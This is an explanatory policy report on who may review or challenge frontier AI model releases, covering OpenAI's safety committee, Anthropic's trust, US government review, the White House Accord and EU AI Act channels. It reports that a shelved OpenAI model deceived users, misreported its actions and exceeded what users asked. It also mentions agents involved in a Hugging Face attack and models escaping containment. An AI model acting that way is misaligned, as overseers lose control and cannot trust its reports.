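The evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It was more deceptive and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. A customer who told an agent to tidy a folder could find that it had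 also changed files elsewhere and left this out of its report.

It is less clear who made the decision. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain explaining it by reference to the company's standards for "staying within scope and authorisation". Neither Rai nor the Free Press Journal names the person or body that decided, or mentions the committee.

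The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's managers stopped the model before the committee had to. They had their own reasons: the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, another of its models had got into an Australian health database, it had just paused some training, and Altman had endorsed slower development that month. But the committee may have asked for the results or signaled that it would not approve the launch. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a model for safety reasons, but we can learn very little from it about whether the committee matters.

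The case would be especially informative if the committee had acted, because Jain's concerns fall partly outside the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. The thresholds measure dangerous abilities, and a model can deceive its users without being better at hacking than its predecessor. The committee's right to stop a model that meets the thresholds seems designed for such cases.

The committee's decision about the previous model is easier to infer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity when it went on sale. Not For Private Gain objected that when OpenAI announced that rating, it had not yet updated its framework to specify safeguards for Critical models. The committee still let the release go ahead. OpenAI had strengthened the protections against harmful hacking, and the committee may have insisted on some of them or accepted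 what the company proposed.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If that is true, OpenAI's directors seem to have broken the promise they made him a year earlier to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

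But the lawsuit seems to take a different legal approach. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's unfair business practices law and another for public nuisance. Neither this account nor the Los Angeles Times' mentions the memorandum or the committee. Bonta may have found it easier to argue that unsafe testing endangered the public than to prove what directors were thinking.

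The case still concerns the committee indirectly, because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that was supposed to supervise OpenAI's safety, is a defendant alongside the company. The complaint alleges "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Internal records could help test that allegation if they showed when the committee learned of the agents' behaviour and what it did. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

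Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter much more than the penalties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

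### Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It has to balance its public mission against the interests of its shareholders and of the people its activities affect, while OpenAI's directors are supposed not to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep that balance from tipping towards profit. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the choice of the other three directors. Investors who bought shares in the listing therefore cannot outvote the founders to demand faster or slower releases. Dario Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive, so the group that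 controls the shareholders' votes overlaps with the management that the board is meant to supervise.

If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could try to persuade the four directors they had appointed, or replace them. Those four are a majority of the board and could press the chief executive to delay the release, or try to remove him. But the trustees would first have to learn of the danger, and replacing directors could easily take longer than the time left before launch.

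It is also unclear how far Anthropic's managers have to defer to the board about a particular model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" requiring them to do so. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say. Neither the trust nor the board is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model.

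Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. They may have picked people who care about the company's mission, but they were also choosing their own supervisors. The structure is at least hard to dismantle, because any change needs substantial agreement among several parties.

OpenAI's history suggests that it can be difficult for a board to control a decision through its power to dismiss executives. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

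Directors who remember this may hesitate to remove a chief executive over one launch. A committee that can postpone a single model has a much less drastic remedy, which doesn't force the whole company to take sides. In this respect OpenAI's arrangement seems better designed than Anthropic's, provided the committee is willing to postpone a release.

### A power that nobody sees in use

A body with a veto, like Pettit's editor, can influence decisions without using it. If OpenAI's engineers expect Kolter to ask how a model behaves in long tasks, they may test for that early and drop a launch date that leaves no time for testing. Anthropic's directors may ask harder questions because the trustees can replace them. On this view, a body that rarely has to intervene may be doing its job well.

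But a committee might also approve everything because its members trusted the executives too much to object. GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they knew the committee would never approve it, but they might have done the same if the committee had not existed.

If OpenAI changed a launch plan after the committee asked for data, that would support the view that the committee influences releases, especially if the change cost OpenAI revenue. Repeated approvals soon after the committee received incomplete reports would suggest that it has little influence. Not For Private Gain recommends that OpenAI disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, and suggests doing so in the annual public report that the memorandum requires. OpenAI could report the number and length of any delays, and what changed, without revealing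 dangerous technical details.

For now, Kolter's testimony makes it reasonable to believe that the committee has some influence. There is no similar evidence for the trust, and its power over releases is less direct. The committee is at level 5 on the scale of standing because it can block a release. The trust is at level 0 for any particular release, but its power over the board gives it far more potential influence than that level suggests.

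Neither body gives anyone else that standing. A hospital that fears an attack, like the evaluators, has no known right to put its case to the committee or the trust. A board committee of the kind the White House Accord calls for can restrain executives, but the people at risk would still depend on its members to anticipate their objections.

### The two bodies in five facts

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
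|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | It is a committee of the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company. The company has to supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs. | The founders were involved in choosing the first trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. |
| What can it see? | The chair receives whatever the company's board receives, including additional information on safety. | Its access to the tests of a particular model is unclear. |
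| What may it publish? | The memorandum contains no duty to publish its objections. Kolter disclosed the delays in court. | It has no known duty to publish objections to a release. |
| What must the developer do when it objects? | Adopt the safeguards the committee requires, or halt the release. | Nothing about a particular model, as far as is known, but the trust can replace four of seven directors. |
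| What has changed as a result? | Kolter testified to two formally requested delays and others that followed from questions. Nothing public links the committee to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. | No stopped or delayed model has come to light. |

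## The US government's review of models before release

METR and Apollo Research examine models inside developers by invitation. US officials have their own authority, but they too have mostly needed an invitation to see a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangerous abilities, extended such agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

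The center can't compel a developer to share a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. When its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could decide what to do about them. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has ignored a warning.

The center is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). By November the center had been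 renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could bring the center more attention and money, but critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted, which would be hard to notice while it isn't publishing its assessments.

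### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before release, and that the version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to about a month. If the executives' objections caused the change, developers successfully contested the rules before they took effect, an opportunity bystanders did not have in any comparable form.

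*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

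The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, and the order sets no timetable for release to the public. It expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, and it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. The tests for designation concern hacking, so a model that deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, would not qualify for that alone.

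The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, until 1 August to work out the details with developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three days later, officials discussed the framework at the White House with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

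Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with such meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't publish, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework, although a developer can't recall a model once its weights are published.

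The framework also reportedly requires a submitted model to be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on access by the developer's own staff. These requirements would address internal deployment, which most arrangements for outside scrutiny leave to the developer, but only for up to 30 days and only after most of the training. By then, the model may already have been on the company's systems for months.

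The White House still hadn't released its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it. There is no sign that the White House has published it since. Taking part in reviews was still voluntary in mid-November, although a bill in Congress would make them mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

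### Three interventions before the framework existed

The White House initially opposed wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws. Anthropic had limited the model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. No formal order or written explanation for the opposition is publicly known. The obvious reason is security, since each additional organisation gives somebody another place to steal or misuse access. But an organisation without access can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems. Anthropic could argue its case to officials in private, while a hospital that wanted access had no known way to take part. Anthropic said on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, that it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear whether the White House had dropped its opposition by then.

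The government used a legal power for the first time against Fable 5. Within days of its release, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, even if they lived in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Anthropic found the ban so complicated to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone. Universities, health systems and banks that relied on Anthropic's models suddenly lost them.

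The government cited national security. Another private company had claimed that it could get past Fable's safeguards, and the public learned of this claim only through the press. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. By Anthropic's own account, officials had earlier tested the model with the company and assured it that the model was safe. Officials could have learned something new after those tests, but outsiders can't tell without a written explanation.

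Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. Fable 5 returned after 19 days according to De Mooy, or 18 according to other accounts, with new safeguards that limited its abilities and switched users to weaker models more often. The government affected when people could use the model, who could use it and which safeguards it had. No outside evaluator is known to have changed a release as much. However, nobody has shown publicly that the new safeguards fixed the fault that had alarmed officials.

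OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, reportedly because the White House had asked it to, and the request alone seems to have been enough. De Mooy could find no legal basis for the informal process of those weeks, only government pressure and developers' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Developers had just seen from Fable's suspension what could happen if they resisted. The government published no reasons or criteria, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, could reply only in private. The model became more widely available after two weeks.

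De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left basic timing questions unanswered, including when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out. The government may have since answered these questions in the secret framework. All three interventions happened before officials finished the framework, so they are better evidence of how the government improvised than of how it reviews models now.

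### The case for review, and for keeping some of it secret

Even some of the government's sharpest critics accept that it should review dangerous models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, calls the security concerns serious and legitimate. Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. A review before release gives officials time to look for ways a model could be misused, and gives trusted partners time to fix weaknesses that the model could find.

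The government can also use knowledge that private evaluators lack. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations don't have the security clearances or capacity to replace government review. Suppose the NSA knows of an unpatched flaw in a common type of router and tests whether a new model can find it. If the agency published the test, attackers would learn about the flaw and developers could train their models to fail it. A private evaluator such as METR could not run the test unless it also knew about the flaw.

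Government reviewers also answer to an elected president, which gives them a stronger claim to a veto than METR would have. But voters can hold officials responsible for a review only if they know roughly what the officials did.

These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the rules. With export controls, De Mooy explains, the government published the encryption strengths and hardware performance levels that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without publishing the tests.

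One possible threshold is the number of calculations used to train a model. An earlier federal rule set it at 10²⁶, and a developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will reach that number. However, a developer could stay just below the threshold, and additional training that takes little computation can make a model much more capable without crossing it. De Mooy therefore recommends using such a threshold only to identify models for closer testing. That would still give a developer some warning that a review was likely.

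### The case that the review is arbitrary

Ball thinks the voluntary order created a compulsory licensing system in practice. He wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, and predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for general release. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became widely available within weeks, so he was partly wrong. But his complaint about the requirements still applies, because the government did not explain what had made either model acceptable.

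The Cato Institute argues that an informal veto is in some ways worse than formal licensing, which it also opposes. A drug regulator has to make technical decisions about specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, and companies can challenge those decisions. An official with an informal veto can punish a company that has fallen out of favour and call it a security measure. There is no proof that this happened to Anthropic, but secrecy would make an improper decision look much like a proper one.

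Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Ball notes that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also thinks developers need large-scale use to improve their safeguards. These are reasons to keep reviews short, though a month's delay might still be justified if the model could disable hospitals.

By August, roughly 100 organisations had selective access, according to De Mooy, under criteria that the government had not published. These organisations can repair their systems and build products before their competitors, and small companies without access don't know how to qualify for it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had also been largely absent when the White House previewed the framework.

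On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists signatories from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages, but argued that it must disclose its standards and how the process works. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Some of these groups want much more regulation than others, so their agreement is stronger evidence that secrecy is a problem than an industry complaint alone would be.

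Government review can also keep other reviewers from testing models. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That month the UK AI Security Institute, which had long worked with developers under voluntary agreements, wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If the press reports are right, the White House's request was enough to interrupt the institute's testing.

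### Publicity, reasons and appeal

The review does badly on Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. Anyone can read the order, but not the framework, and the White House has not published the results or a list of the models it has reviewed. Even a short announcement that a review had ended in approval, with or without conditions, would inform the public without helping an attacker.

The government's reasons are harder to judge. National security is a relevant reason to suspend a model, and most people at risk would accept it. But the phrase covers so many situations that citing it doesn't explain why 19 days and new safeguards were enough. The government could explain this in a written finding without including instructions for exploiting the weakness.

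Fable 5's return shows that the government can reverse a decision, which is part of what revision requires. But Anthropic had to negotiate with the administration that had imposed the controls, and no separate body ruled on whether they were justified. The order gives developers no right of appeal, though it doesn't remove rights they may have under other laws. De Mooy proposes that officials give written reasons, specify how a developer can get any restriction lifted, and allow an appeal to a different government authority. She would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. That would prevent indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency missed the deadline.

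A right of appeal for developers would still exclude bystanders. Suppose officials approve a model that a group of hospitals considers too dangerous to release. The hospitals don't know that the review took place, can't see the grounds for approval and have no way to object. They benefit if the officials are careful, but they have no more standing in the government's review than they have before OpenAI's safety committee.

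The voluntary framework comes close to level 3 on the scale of standing, because officials can ask for time before a release but a developer may decline to take part. The same government reached level 5 when it used export controls. Cato argues that this power undermines the claim that the framework is voluntary. Developers will have export controls in mind when they decide whether to refuse a review.

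### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration endorsed a different kind of outside scrutiny, in which companies hire their own reviewers. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

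The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor could therefore report that a company's monitoring misses a quarter of attempted break-ins by its agents, but deciding whether to release the model anyway isn't part of the task. If a company's own rules permit a dangerous release, an auditor could still find that every control worked as intended.

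The board committee is supposed to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. This would improve on the announced terms for METR and Apollo, which give them no way to report to a board. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. The accord's value would also depend on what "independent" means, given the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

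The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The government names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalties, and the text leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Punishing a company for a weak audit would be harder, because the text contains no standard for a good one.

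The document did mark a political change. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and that officials had distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so they had less to change under the accord than companies that had made no such promise.

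The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. That could help smaller companies learn what a good audit involves, but competitors who coordinate may face antitrust challenges. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The consultation gives outsiders a chance to comment on policy, but not on particular releases.

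Since then, OpenAI has counted its November agreements with embedded assessors towards the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the signatories set on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but a company could meet all of them without giving its auditor any say in a release.

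### The review and the accord in five facts

| Question | US government review | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewers? | The government does. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. | Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord contains no rule on payment. |
| What can they see? | Nearly finished closed models for up to 30 days, if the developer offers them. | The accord sets no minimum access. |
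| What may they publish? | The tests are classified, and the White House has kept the framework secret. | The accord contains no right or duty to publish. |
| What must the developer do when they object? | Nothing under the voluntary framework. It must obey an export-control order. | The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord has no penalties. |
| What has changed as a result? | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and brought it back with tighter safeguards. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for two weeks. | OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord. No release is known to have changed. |

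## Legal rights to challenge a model in Europe and the American states

American bystanders can't make the federal government review a model or explain why it approved one. The European Union's AI Act gives both a panel of scientists and the companies that build products on a developer's model a legal right to raise concerns with a regulator. Illinois will instead require developers to hire auditors. A developer can't cancel these arrangements the way it could cancel a contract with METR, but none of them requires it to hold back a model while someone considers an objection.

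### Who may complain in Europe

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

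Members of the public can use Article 85 of the Act to report some AI products to the AI Office, but not to report breaches of the duties that apply to the underlying models. A hospital, for example, could use it to report certain products built on a model, but not to argue that the developer had tested the model too little.

The hospital would have a better chance if it had built its own scheduling assistant on the model. It would then probably count as a "downstream provider", which Article 89 allows to complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules for models. These rules cover technical documentation and copyright, and for the most advanced models also risk evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The hospital would have to show that it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and sign it. It could argue that the developer's risk tests were inadequate, which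 is about as close as a private organisation in Europe can come to contesting a release.

Few companies may want to complain, because the channel isn't anonymous and they depend on the developer for a model their own products need. They also usually get the model only after the developer has started selling it, and as customers they are more likely to notice missing documentation than a danger to strangers.

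Employees and contractors have a safer option, an anonymous inbox that the AI Office runs for people with inside knowledge. The Office can ask them follow-up questions through it without learning who they are. An OpenAI engineer who was afraid to speak to Apollo's assessors could use the inbox without asking the company which channels it had approved.

### From a scientist's concern to a Commission decision

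The European Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. According to the Commission, its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms and most work in academia. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. That rule may be hard to apply strictly, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for organisations that need developers' cooperation. Apollo, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI. Members must publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts.

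The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that the model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

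Suppose a developer has given a few European customers a preview of a model and plans to release it widely in five weeks. A panel member tests the preview and finds that the model can take over software used in electricity substations in several countries.

A panel member would first want to see the developer's own tests. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask for them, and the Commission's staff decide who becomes one. The rapporteur also needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer, but only the rapporteur and her contributors, normally two, may read them.

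She needs 31 votes, a majority of the whole panel, to issue the alert. If her case rests on the confidential documents, nearly all of her colleagues would have to vote without reading them. She could skip the request and rely on her own tests, since an alert can use information the panel has gathered itself. But the developer could then more easily reply that she had misunderstood the model.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the office receives it. The office must then either start one of the measures the Act allows or close the alert. It has to give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation contains no similar duty when it closes an alert. This is odd, because the panel would need an explanation more after 31 experts had warned of a danger.

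If the AI Office takes the alert seriously, it informs the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Commission can then demand more information or conduct its own evaluation of the model, possibly with help from panel members. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so it could agree fully with the alert and still choose a mild response.

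If the AI Office took the full two weeks over the documents and another two over the alert, four of the five weeks would pass before any evaluation began. The developer could release the model in the meantime. The panel therefore reaches level 4 on the scale of standing without the level 3 power to delay a release. The Commission is at level 5.

The rules are less clear for a model that the developer has not offered to anyone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. If it doesn't, the panel could have the most trouble acting before release, when a developer could most easily respond to a warning.

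### Questions before alerts

No qualified alert, and no complaint by a downstream company, had become public by late November 2026. Complaints can remain confidential, so the Commission may have received some.

The panel has so far been more involved in the Commission's questions to developers. On 29 August, the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information under the Act. Some concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, though the Commission did not name the recipients. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office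 asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

A developer can face a fine for giving misleading answers to such questions from the Commission, but not for giving them to an embedded evaluator. The panel may also find it easier to shape a request that the AI Office already plans to send than to assemble 31 votes for an alert. But the office decides when to send a request, and there is no public evidence that the answers have changed a release.

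Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that asked European leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories worried that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office had recently gained 38 staff, according to *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express), and the extra staff should help it check more of those declarations.

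### External evaluators under the code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta did not sign.

Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. The code exempts a developer if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. It also exempts a developer that searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified, though that developer must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

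Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since a minor update may not need a full outside evaluation and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer makes the initial judgement that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which an outside evaluator might have disputed. The exception for a shortage of evaluators could also reward a developer for offering unattractive terms. If evaluators turned down a contract because it let the developer rewrite their findings, the developer might claim that it had searched and found nobody. The AI Office would have to examine the negotiations to tell this from a real shortage.

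The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question a model and read its answers but learn little else. At the middle level, they can see some of what happens inside the model and are given substantial information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings fully and retrain it to see what it could do. The paper recommends the highest level when a release decision depends on the result. It also notes that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could involve good evaluators and still give them little chance of finding a subtle fault.

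This part of the code does not require the developer to follow an evaluator's advice. If Apollo again advised against releasing a model, the developer would have to consider the evidence but would still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. The AI Office could later question that decision, which makes an outside warning harder to ignore than Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 was in 2025, when no regulator could yet enforce the Act.

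### Audits in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of frontier models to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law. Its requirements include publishing a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

As under the White House Accord, a developer could pass its audit even if its own rules permitted a dangerous release. For example, a developer's framework might allow a model's release if the model's filters stop 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If the filters stopped 97% in testing and the developer released the model, the auditor would correctly find that the developer had followed its rules. A critic could point out that an attacker may ask a hundred times. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at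 least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The auditor and the critic could agree on all these facts, but only the critic would be asking whether it was safe to release a model whose filters stop just 95% of requests.

An annual audit may also come months after the release. It may still discourage a developer from skipping an inconvenient test, but it gives no one, including the auditor, a right to object to a particular release.

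California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to submit summaries to officials every quarter, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the law doesn't specify what developers should disclose about these models or make public. A summary could therefore alert an official to a dangerous model before its release, but an outside critic might never learn of it.

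Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the organisations that certify or audit AI models. The version of SB 813 that its sponsor put forward in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite bills before the final vote, so these versions are a better guide to the measures' purpose than to their exact terms. Supervising auditors could make their reports more trustworthy, but it wouldn't give bystanders a hearing, and the legal defence for developers could make it harder for bystanders to challenge a model that has hurt them.

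### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois by having outsiders judge whether a safety framework is good enough. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. Its stated aims include uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

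The bill's requirements increase with company size. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of the bill, explains that large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the preceding three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the company's framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including when the company uses its models internally. In the filter example, this organisation could object to the 95% threshold itself.

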